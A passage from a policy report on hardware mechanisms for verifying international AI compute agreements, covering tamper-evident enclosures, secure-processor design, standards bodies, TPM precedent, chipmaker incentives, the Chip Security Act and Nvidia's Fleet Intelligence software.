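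Tamper evidence is also closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but notes that they only detect tampering and need some form of enforcement alongside them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years.

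One reason for stronger protection is that inspectors may find broken seals too late. Suppose they visit every three months, and an owner breaks the seals on 100 Vera Rubin racks the day after a visit. By the next visit, the racks could have far exceeded the limit in the training example, just as they could under an outdated three-month licence, and the model would already exist. Cameras and regular signals from the enclosure would alert inspectors sooner. Seals can also fail, and Petrie and Aarne mention that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War designs.

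Nobody can currently promise that a product will resist a determined state. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is unknown. Current trusted execution environments also have known physical weaknesses, so they can't replace an enclosure.

Tamper evidence therefore seems sufficient for a treaty that limits training compute, if monitoring is frequent and the other parties are ready to respond to a violation. It isn't sufficient to protect a model that would be dangerous if stolen, because discovering the theft wouldn't undo it. It also can't stop a state that openly leaves the treaty. A specification could define separate security grades for these purposes, so the first treaty could take effect before the strongest enclosure is ready.

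### One shared design or several?

If all chipmakers used the same secure processor, auditors could concentrate on it. With forty person-years for review, for example, they could spend all forty on one shared design instead of eight on each of five separate designs. A small design also makes it more practical to prove mathematically that the processor meets the specification. Baker and colleagues contrast the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code, with hypervisors (programs that isolate virtual machines) that have only tens of thousands.

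One flaw would affect every product. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that found such a flaw might be able to exploit it across all its accelerators. An update could fix many flaws, but manufacturers often build a chip's first startup code permanently into the hardware, where no update can repair it. Baker and colleagues cite a flaw in this code in Apple chips.

Using several designs is a standard way to limit such damage, but it helps less when the owner is the adversary. A developer that wants to cheat can buy the product with the weakest security, however secure the others are. Using two different processors in a single device helps more, because an attacker would have to defeat both to forge a report.

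The best compromise is probably one published interface and one set of tests, with at least two independently designed secure processors that implement the interface and pass the tests. High-security devices could contain two of these processors. This wouldn't protect against a mistake in the specification itself, so the specification should receive the most scrutiny.

### What has AI-assisted verification achieved?

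AI could make these reviews cheaper. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated workflow on one module of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the chip. Language models identified what needed protection, described a possible attack, and wrote a test plan and the code to run it in a simulator.

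The simulation sent 31 requests. The module forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the workflow flagged all 30 as violations. The last request used an address that belonged to no component. The workflow also traced the behavior to one line of the design, which keeps the module always ready to accept requests, and proposed three ways to add a check.

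All 30 violations have the same cause, so this doesn't mean that AI finds 97% of flaws. Hasan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this module, since another part of a complete chip might block unauthorized requests before they reach it. They didn't compare the workflow with human engineers or test whether it could find deliberate sabotage. NVDLA is also far simpler than an accelerator for frontier training.

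The result is still relevant to the interface, because a specification that lets a secure processor read memory or halt a job creates a similar entry point, and the accelerator must check who is using it. AI could write and run thousands of such tests for each new firmware version, and simulation or formal proof could confirm what it finds.

AI reviewers might also ease the conflict over trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors to check developers' claims, partly because their operators can erase confidential information from their memory afterward. Similarly, an AI system on a computer that both sides trust could examine a maker's private chip design, report only whether it meets the specification, and then have its memory of the design erased. Both sides would first have to agree on an AI system and test it on designs in which they had planted flaws.

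## Who could write the specification, and how long would it take?

Products can't be tested against this specification until someone writes it, but several organisations already control standards that would form parts of it. DMTF sets the format of messages between chips, PCI-SIG (the industry group behind PCIe) sets the rules for locking a device's settings, and the IETF sets the format for attestation evidence. The choice of coordinating organisation would determine who gets a vote, who can charge for patents and whether Chinese companies can take part.

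### The candidates

| Body | What it controls | Who decides | Patent terms | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCP | Server and accelerator hardware, GPU management requirements | Member companies, through project groups | Contributors usually license their patents free | Baidu, H3C and Inspur have helped with specifications |
| DMTF | SPDM, MCTP, PLDM, Redfish | Member companies | Some parts may need a licence from a patent holder | Lenovo has held a board seat |
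| PCI-SIG | PCIe, IDE, TDISP | Member companies and an elected board | Reasonable terms, open to everyone | Chinese companies can join |
| Trusted Computing Group | DICE, the TPM | Member companies and a board | Reasonable terms, open to everyone | Huawei and Lenovo were on the board in 2016 |
| UALink Consortium | The UALink network | Member companies and a board | Set by the membership agreement | Alibaba joined the board in 2025 |
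| IETF | RATS, EAT | Individuals, by rough consensus | Participants must disclose patents but needn't license them | Open to anyone |
| NIST | FIPS 140-3, US encryption standards | The US government, after public comment | NIST asks patent holders to offer reasonable terms | Comments only |
| ISO/IEC | International standards, including SPDM | National standards bodies | Free or reasonable terms | China votes |
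| ITU | International telecommunications standards | Governments, with companies as lesser members | Same policy as ISO/IEC | China votes |

OCP looks like the best home for the common specification. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, says OCP's members include almost every large semiconductor and computing firm. Shah (2022), in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*, names Apple and Amazon as the exceptions at the time. Engineers at Chinese companies have also worked on OCP's accelerator hardware. Zhao, Jin and colleagues from Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu wrote the *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*. OCP thanked Google, Intel, Meta and the Chinese server makers H3C and Inspur for their extra efforts on version 1.5 (2022).

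The Open Compute Project's (OCP's) patent terms suit an open-source secure processor. OCP lists the accelerator module under an Open Web Foundation agreement, in which contributors promise not to charge for patents that their own contributions need. PCI-SIG and the Trusted Computing Group use "reasonable" terms, which let a patent holder charge as long as it offers everyone a licence. A fee per chip would be awkward for a design that anyone may copy. But OCP's agreement doesn't bind companies that contribute nothing, so a patent holder could stay out, wait for chipmakers to adopt the interface and then ask for payment.

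A bigger problem is that OCP's most powerful members own many of the data centers that inspectors would visit, so they would have an interest in a specification that is cheap and easy to meet. Governments could limit this by writing the requirements themselves, such as which attacks a device must resist and what its reports must prove, and leaving the message formats to companies.

Countries already hold the votes at ISO/IEC and the ITU, which suits a treaty, but chipmakers would still have to supply the design. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a session where the non-profit Atlas Computing presented flexHEG, but mentions no plan to standardise it. NIST could issue a specification without anyone else's vote, but a rival government might not accept its judgement. Both of the encryption standards that the NSA allegedly weakened came from NIST or its predecessor.

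Dividing the work among several standards bodies therefore seems most likely to succeed. OCP would publish the profile and the rule for counting operations. DMTF and the IETF would define any missing messages and claims, and PCI-SIG would have to approve a role for inspectors in TDISP. ISO/IEC could later adopt the stable parts so that a treaty could cite them.

### Can American and Chinese engineers work on it together?

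US export rules cover information as well as chips. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. American companies then had to work out what their engineers could say in standards meetings that Huawei attended. *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants in Standards Activities*, a 2024 note from the law firm Wiley, traces the exceptions for standards work to a temporary licence issued that month, which covered work with Huawei on 5G.

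Later rules widened the exception to every organisation on the list, provided participants intended to publish the resulting standard. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities* explains that one of these rules covered technology under the lightest controls, plus some cryptography.

In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) went further. It places certain technology outside the export regulations when someone releases it for a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. The bureau reasoned that losing leadership in standards would harm national security far more than sharing "low-level technology" with listed companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export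 Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024).

Message formats, commands and counting rules would probably qualify for the exemption, because they reveal little about how to build an accelerator. An Nvidia engineer would probably still need a licence to explain how a counter connects to the matrix circuits of an advanced chip. The working group could mostly avoid needing licences by specifying only what crosses the interface. But keeping part of the specification secret, as Baker and colleagues suggest for some details of verification, would risk losing the exemption for that part.

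Companies that are allowed to discuss a standard may still not be allowed to sell products that use it. As of 2015, China allowed companies to sell only state-certified encryption hardware and banned the sale of foreign encryption products, according to slides from the International Cryptographic Module Conference, *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015). Trusted Platform Modules were among the products that needed certification.

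### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in ordinary PCs, is the closest precedent for the interface. It stores keys and records which software the computer loads at startup. TPMs from many makers accept the same commands.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft found the Trusted Computing Group, and the first TPMs come into use |
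| 2006 | Laptops with built-in TPMs go on sale, and China forms a group to develop an alternative |
| December 2007 | China issues the specification for its own chip |
| August 2009 | TPM 1.2 becomes an ISO/IEC standard |
| April 2014 | The Trusted Computing Group announces TPM 2.0 |
| October 2014 | Germany asks for the withdrawal of TPM 2.0 from ISO/IEC |
| June 2015 | The Trusted Computing Group announces that ISO/IEC's members have approved TPM 2.0 |
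| December 2015 | The approved standard becomes available |

TPMs were in use six years before Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced the first international standard. The group used a faster procedure in which an industry body submits a finished specification and national bodies vote on it. Even so, TPM 2.0 became available as an ISO/IEC standard only 20 months after it was announced.

Germany's standards institute, DIN (2014), objected to both the chip and the procedure. Its main concern was that owners would lose control of their own computers, including those of the German government. Most of its objections would come up again with a secure processor:

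| German objection to TPM 2.0 | How it would apply to a secure processor |
|---|---|
| The chip is on at delivery, and the owner can't switch it off completely | A device that only verifies could have an off switch, because an owner who used it would get no certificates. An enforcing device couldn't |
| The owner doesn't control all the keys | Governance requires this, so it would need political agreement |
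| Anonymous attestation is optional | A profile could make it compulsory for statements that leave the building |
| A chip can comply without supporting many of the commands, and there is no minimum key length | A profile could fix both |
| The procedure left too little time for consultation on a much more complex document | Governments could take part from the first draft |

DIN suggested a separate profile for each type of computer, with at least one that kept the older chip's guarantees for owners. Secure processors could use the same solution, with one profile for devices that only verify and another for those that enforce rules.

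Germany alone could not have blocked TPM 2.0. An international standard needs approval from 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO/IEC, *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 1*, 2009). Trusted Computing Group (2015) lists 23 countries that voted for TPM 2.0, including China, Russia and the United States, but not Germany. Blocking it would have taken eight votes against.

China voted for the TPM but also kept its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, China developed the TCM because it had security concerns and wanted to own the intellectual property. A later draft standard would have required the TCM in office equipment such as printers. Foreign suppliers objected in 2023 that replacing their TPMs would cost too much, and the final version in September 2024 made the TCM optional. But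 China hasn't abandoned its own approach. It planned to revise its trusted computing standard for servers in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology*.

The two sides have moved closer in some ways. Trusted Computing Group (2016) announced that Huawei had joined its board. The group later added support for encryption with China's SM2 algorithm after members in Greater China proposed it, according to a moderator in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Does the TPM2.0 module in the AGX Orin module support China's national commercial cryptography algorithms (SM2/SM3/SM4)?* A specification for secure processors should be designed from the start so that American and Chinese processors can use different algorithms and still send reports with the same fields and units.

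ISO/IEC has been slow to update its TPM standard. The 2015 edition of the architecture is still current, and its replacement reached the stage at which national bodies review a draft on 21 July 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The Trusted Computing Group's own specification was at version 184 by March 2025. An ISO/IEC standard for secure processors should therefore contain only the parts that rarely change, and refer to a separate list for number formats and algorithms.

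### Why rivals agreed on Caliptra and GPU management

Caliptra went from announcement to version 1.0 in about a year. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched it in October 2022 with version 0.5, which companies could license for free and try on FPGAs before designing a chip. Microsoft presented version 1.0 at OCP's summit in October 2023.

At the launch, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said the industry had been heading toward several separate solutions, which would have been bad for everyone. Each company could save work by sharing a security block without sharing the parts of its chips that win customers. But a free design doesn't guarantee quick adoption. Shah reported that executives from Microsoft and Google didn't say whether or when their cloud services would use it.

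The OCP requirements for managing GPUs came from a more immediate problem. Blocker and colleagues, who worked for Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, explain that cloud companies needed a lot of time and effort to add each new accelerator design to their data centers, and suppliers had to meet different demands from each customer. Microsoft announced the joint project in October 2023.

*GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) describes how a software tool can check whether a product complies with the group's Redfish profile. An Intel engineer later posted a draft of version 1.1 of the interface specification for review (Leung, *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*). The Redfish profile is the best model for a first version of the secure-processor specification because it builds on a system the companies already use.

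Rival companies can also agree quickly on how chips represent numbers. The alliance behind the shared low-precision formats began in 2023, and OCP released the specification for them by October of that year. A rule for counting operations is about as short as that specification, but would be more controversial because it would affect which training runs are legal.

All these efforts saved their members money or work. Workload reports for a rival government would do neither, so chipmakers would need another reason to cooperate.

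### How much work remains?

CNAS proposes the smallest step. NIST would work with industry to collect the existing standards, find where they fall short for hardware-based governance, and fill the gaps. That would produce something close to a profile, and regulations could refer to it. CNAS would leave riskier research to other US programmes. For example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would handle early projects, and the Microelectronics Commons, a defense network that helps turn laboratory work into products, would handle prototypes.

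The IFP essay's $30 million programme would build the technology itself. Ammann and Dalrymple suggest two ways to organise it. A programme like DARPA's could fund several teams with competing designs. A focused research organisation, which is a temporary non-profit with a single technical goal, could move faster with one team. They advise against separate academic grants, which they expect would be slow and too far removed from frontier hardware. The programme should end with a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

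Petrie and Aarne give a budget of $10 million to $100 million for an outside group to develop flexHEG. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclosure | A design that reveals tampering and suits existing data centers | 2–10 |
| Secure processor | A review of existing NICs, then an open-source processor design | 12–44 |
| Compute graph | A language for declaring operations, and ways to check the declarations | About 24 |
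| Automated checks | Software that decides whether the declared work follows the rules | 14 or more |
| **Total** | | **52–92 or more** |

If a person-year costs $400,000 with overheads, the total comes to about $21 million to $37 million. IFP's $30 million would cover most of this range, but not much else. The estimate leaves out the work of combining the four results and the cost of manufacturing test chips.

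Each project depends on the ones before it, but much of the work can happen in parallel. Researchers could prototype the compute graph on an existing programmable NIC, for example, before anyone has built a secure processor.

The compute-graph project would come closest to producing a standard interface, though none of the projects would produce one. Its team would first measure exactly when different accelerators run kernels and change their memory, then write the protocol for declaring operations. A standards committee that tried to define that protocol today would have to guess at the timing.

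### Can it still happen by 2027?

Petrie and Aarne set their 2027 goal because companies planned to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and might still be using that hardware for AI development after 2030. But they estimate that integrated hardware would need one to four years of redesign, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips, counted from when a chipmaker begins work.

| Work begins | All leading designs include it | Older chips drop out of frontier work |
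|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | April 2026 to April 2029 | December 2028 to February 2033 |
| January 2027 | January 2028 to January 2031 | September 2030 to November 2034 |

Even if every chipmaker had started when Petrie and Aarne published their report, older accelerators would have remained useful for frontier training until at least the end of 2028. New data centers could have had the technology in 2027, but other developers could still have trained frontier models without it.

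As of December 2026, no chipmaker appears to have announced an accelerator with this interface, so integrated hardware cannot meet the 2027 goal. Retrofitted devices or firmware updates could take two to four years if they are easy to integrate, so a project begun in January 2027 could finish between 2029 and 2031.

The range for integrated hardware is rough. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes three years. If that is right and work began in January 2027, the new chips would displace older ones between September 2032 and November 2033. AI tools might shorten the design stage, but factories would still need time to make the chips. Displacement could also take longer than estimated, because the estimate assumes that the total computing power of installed chips keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If an electricity shortage slowed that growth,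 older chips would stay useful for longer.

### A profile first, or a complete interface?

The specification could start as a profile of existing standards that fixes the SPDM options, defines the basic workload report, and adds tests. Later versions could add memory reads, declared operations, Interlocks and commands as researchers work out how to implement them securely.

The alternative is to design the complete interface and publish it with a reference implementation, a working example that other developers can copy or compare with their own. Unlike TDISP, this design could assume from the start that the owner is the adversary. Its parts would also fit together better than a collection of standards written for other purposes.

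| | Profile first | Complete interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before a specification is ready | Perhaps one year | About three years of research, then standardisation |
| First use | Possibly firmware on existing chips | New accelerators |
| Main strength | Early experience with real products | Better protection against the owner |
| Main risk | A weak first version becomes permanent | It arrives too late or suits only the prototype's hardware |

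One year to write a profile is optimistic but plausible, given how quickly companies finished Caliptra 1.0 and the low-precision number formats. The complete interface would take 6.7 to 10.9 years, with three years of research followed by 3.7 to 7.9 years to design new chips and replace old ones. If work started in January 2027, older chips would drop out of frontier work between September 2033 and November 2037. Chipmakers could shorten this by starting their designs before the research ends, but they would risk building hardware for an interface that later changes.

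Starting with a profile seems better, as long as research on the complete interface begins at the same time. Companies would have to settle what counts as an operation, and governments would get practice checking reports while the stakes are lower. To keep a weak version from becoming permanent, the profile could have an expiry date, and each report could include the security grade of the device that produced it.

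The profile should have a reference implementation, but the written text should take priority. DIN complained that the TPM 2.0 standard referred to example code that wasn't part of the standard, and the standard stated that the code probably contained errors. If chipmakers all copied the same code, those errors could end up in every product. Before approving the profile, OCP could require two independent teams to build working versions from the text alone. Any differences between the versions would show where the text was unclear.

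The first version should also be designed for compatibility with later ones. TPM 2.0 wasn't backward compatible with TPM 1.2, and a similar break would be expensive in a data center full of accelerators. The profile should therefore reserve message types for memory reads, declared operations and commands, and let a secure processor query which of them an accelerator supports. A secure processor made in 2032 could then still get a basic report from an accelerator made in 2028.

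## Why would chipmakers adopt it?

A specification has no effect until chipmakers build products that follow it. Customers already pay for features that identify a chip and encrypt its data, but there is much less commercial demand for workload reports. The US bill closest to passing probably won't require them.

### What could customers and exports offer?

Confidential computing is the clearest source of demand, because cloud customers want to hide their data and models from the cloud provider. Chipmakers have been adding the necessary identity and encryption features without any treaty requiring them.

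Customers who use confidential computing want fewer outsiders to see their work, which is why Nvidia turns off performance counters in its full confidential mode. Their demand therefore gives chipmakers a reason to adopt the identity and encryption parts of the specification but to leave out workload reports.

Hardware that protects weights from theft is closer to what governance needs. A developer that fears a foreign intelligence service might want a secure enclosure and an Interlock that limits how much data can leave the cluster. The same hardware could carry governance reports, but the developer would want to hold the keys itself and might still refuse an outside inspector.

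Easier exports would reward the chipmaker directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Anywhere in the world, a data center also needs a licence for such chips if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. (The measure is also a precedent for a common counting rule, since it gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.)

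Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it remotely, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. A secure processor could help a cloud company prove how much computing each job used, although the company would still have to verify who the customer was. The US government has so far not offered to approve exports faster in return for such evidence, but if it did, chipmakers would have a reason to support workload reports.

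### What would adoption cost?

Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000, and a secure processor and enclosure add 5% of that, or $1,500. Suppose also that the chipmaker can't raise its price and has to spend $50 million on design. To break even, it needs more sales:

extra sales needed = (added hardware cost + design cost per chip) ÷ (gross profit per chip − added hardware cost)

| | Large chipmaker | Small chipmaker |
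|---|---|---|
| Chips sold without the interface | 5 million | 100,000 |
| Gross profit per chip | $22,500 | $15,000 |
| Added hardware cost | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Design cost per chip | $10 | $500 |
| Extra sales needed | 7% | 15% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a small company may find a new security requirement harder to afford. They leave out any loss of performance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that extra components, power use and processing could slow the development of frontier models, even if the effect on each chip is small.

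Another drawback for chipmakers is that the interface could expose their designs, especially if the secure processor reads memory or outsiders ask to examine the circuits behind the counters. A secure processor at the edge of the rack would reveal less.

Foreign buyers may worry about who controls the mechanism. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but argues that a government mandate would create the impression of deeper US control over American AI technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly warns that a badly designed law could erode the trust that supports American chip sales. If only American chips had the mechanism, a distrustful buyer could turn to a Chinese supplier.

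### Nvidia and its challengers

Nvidia sells the accelerator, the network card, the switches and the security software as one system. A common interface would let another company supply the control point. It would also make a rival's accelerator easier to substitute for Nvidia's, because an inspector could check both in the same way. Nvidia therefore has a reason to offer its own tracking software but resist a standard that others control.

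Chinese distrust costs Nvidia less than it once did. Bloomberg's Eastland reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia has more to lose in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe, where buyers can still choose its best products.

AMD has more to gain from an open standard. It helped launch Caliptra and UALink, and a shared test suite would let a government or cloud company accept AMD's accelerators without studying a new security system. But AMD would have to spread its design costs over fewer chips, and it depends on exports. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* names AMD, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies the proposed export laws could hurt.

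Google and Amazon install many of their accelerators in their own data centers. Google was already tracking the location of its in-house AI chips for security in 2025, according to two people quoted in Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Amazon designs its own accelerators, NICs and Nitro security chips, so it could build a trial system without asking another chipmaker for access. Both companies are therefore good candidates for a first version, but they have little reason to volunteer because they would own the chips being inspected.

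A standard interface would appeal to a small chipmaker competing with larger ones because it would make a ready-made secure processor available. The company could use an approved open design instead of persuading every customer to trust a new one. This would help only if using the common design cost much less than developing its own.

### From workload verification to audits

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which aims to stop smugglers from moving American chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025.

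Cotton's bill would have required location checks within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. If the department judged any further mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within two years of completing the study, and those mechanisms could have included a secure processor.

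The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42–0 in March 2026 (Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). On 28 June, Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location checks within 180 days | A way to detect illegal diversion within one year |
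| Accepted methods | Left to the Commerce Department | On-site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks or other reliable methods |
| Workload verification | The department must study it | Not mentioned |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | The department must study it | Not mentioned; no instruction to require a kill switch |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if the department finds them appropriate | Optional for the department |
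| Waiver | None | Available if foreign competition makes the rule too burdensome |

The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the department to require physical hardware changes for location checks. It does not ban such changes or kill switches, so the department would keep any other power it has to demand them. If the president signed the amendment's text on 31 December 2026, the first rule would be due by the end of 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to review stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more years to require them.

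The Act now looks likely to pass. The export bills gained momentum in November 2026 because of a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows the law. The Senate's defense bill already included the Act by then, although President Trump had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

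On 4 December, Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed, had agreed to put it in the final defense bill with minimal changes. Congressional leaders hadn't yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but this one contains other disputed measures. Twelve senators want leaders to drop provisions on military technology cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

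### Why the law could pass without creating an interface

Under the House amendment, the Commerce Department could accept a company's attestation that it still controls its chips, or inspectors could visit a data center and count them. Neither method requires any change to an accelerator. Even a ping-based check needs only a small part of what a secure processor would do. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Because signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km per second, the delay sets a maximum distance:

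maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km of cable away from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to notice a chip in Beijing, but not to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

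The chip can do all this with its own key and firmware. It doesn't have to open its memory to another device, obey a command or count operations, so the developer in the training example could pass every location check and still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

The amendment also applies only to exported chips, so a rival government couldn't use it to check American developers in the United States. It excludes CPUs and network switches, and it lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. Each chipmaker could therefore comply with its own system, which wouldn't have to work with the others.

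The government wouldn't spend much on the problem either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the committee's version of the bill would cost about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, less than half of IFP's proposed research budget.

Still, the amendment allows for a standard. It directs the department to look for incentives for companies to adopt security mechanisms, and to recommend looser export rules for chips that have them. The department could offer faster approval for chips that use the common profile, though it would not be required to.

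### The industry's objections and Nvidia's own software

The chip industry first argued that the requirements might not be possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). It also called the security features complex and costly, and said that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips.

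Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Act and once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

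Less than three weeks after Foster's account, Nvidia announced a requirement that supports it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia made the announcement days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress.

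Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's server. According to TecnoAndroid, the program reads data about the accelerators and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the system can also use attestation to check that the hardware is genuine and its configuration hasn't changed. Customers can then show US inspectors which chips they have and where they are.

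TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites. Nvidia hasn't announced penalties for customers who refuse, and Voltgrid News found no start date.

The claim that location tracking is infeasible now looks weak. The association's objection applies much better to a secure-processor interface, which is new and untested. Fleet Intelligence could provide useful experience with collecting signed evidence from many sites, but its data goes to Nvidia, which also decides what the software reports. A rival government would need an independent secure processor and a workload report that it could check without trusting Nvidia.

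NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter to Congress in which six companies took the opposite position from the association. These companies sell tracking technology, so they would profit from a mandate. They said better checks would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. That is plausible for countries where approval is slow, but only if the Commerce Department relaxes its rules.

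### A law that requires a licence

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. In May 2025, Foster described a similar plan in which chips without a valid licence wouldn't start. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would help officials find a smuggled chip but wouldn't let them disable it, as the Argentine news site Infobae notes.

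Foster's bill would bring the law closer to the enforcement part of the specification, because chips would need a way to check for a valid signature and not run without one. But it wouldn't guarantee a common interface. Nvidia could put the check in its own firmware and keep the signing keys, while AMD built a separate system. An outside company would then have no way to supply or inspect the secure processor.

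To produce a standard, the bill would have to specify the licence format and require each chipmaker to accept keys from an approved authority. It would also need independent conformance tests. Even then, a licence check wouldn't show whether a training run stayed below a limit. Foster hasn't published the bill's text, and the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January doesn't ensure that the bill would pass.

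### The backdoor objection

A mechanism that can stop a chip against its owner's wishes will also work for anyone who steals the right keys or finds a flaw. Chipmakers sell the same accelerators to companies, hospitals and armed forces, so one flaw could disrupt all of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that older chips might remain vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them. Even if the mechanism works perfectly, the buyer still has to trust every future government that controls it.

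China has already raised this concern. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and asked for documents. It didn't publish evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. But the episode shows that even a proposal for location tracking can make a foreign government suspicious.

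Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have kill switches or backdoors, which he distinguished from optional software that the customer controls. The Fleet Intelligence software fitted that description when customers could choose whether to install it, but foreign neoclouds will no longer have that choice. It only reads data, so it isn't a kill switch, but a foreign customer may still see it as American surveillance.

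The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Act, replies that the Act requires no specific technology and that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. This answers only part of the objection, because the House amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

FlexHEG's supporters have a better answer, because an open design under joint control wouldn't require the buyer to trust one government:

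| Worry | How an open, multi-party design could help | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| The chip contains a secret command | Experts from rival states audit the secure processor and scan random samples | The accelerator itself may still be secret |
| One government changes the rules | Several governments must sign each update | A government without a veto could lose the vote |
| A thief steals a signing key | The thief needs several keys | A software flaw might let an attacker bypass the signatures |
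| An attacker uses the stop command | A device that only verifies has no stop command | The device may still read private data |

A foreign buyer already depends on firmware that only the chipmaker can sign. A jointly controlled secure processor could reduce this dependence, but only if the chipmaker also needed the other parties' approval to change the accelerator's firmware. Otherwise the buyer would have to trust the secure processor as well as the chipmaker.

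The open design is therefore a convincing reply if the device only verifies and the buyer's government helps control it. It is less convincing if the device can halt accelerators, and it is no reply if Washington or Nvidia alone controls the mechanism.

### Clipper and CableCARD

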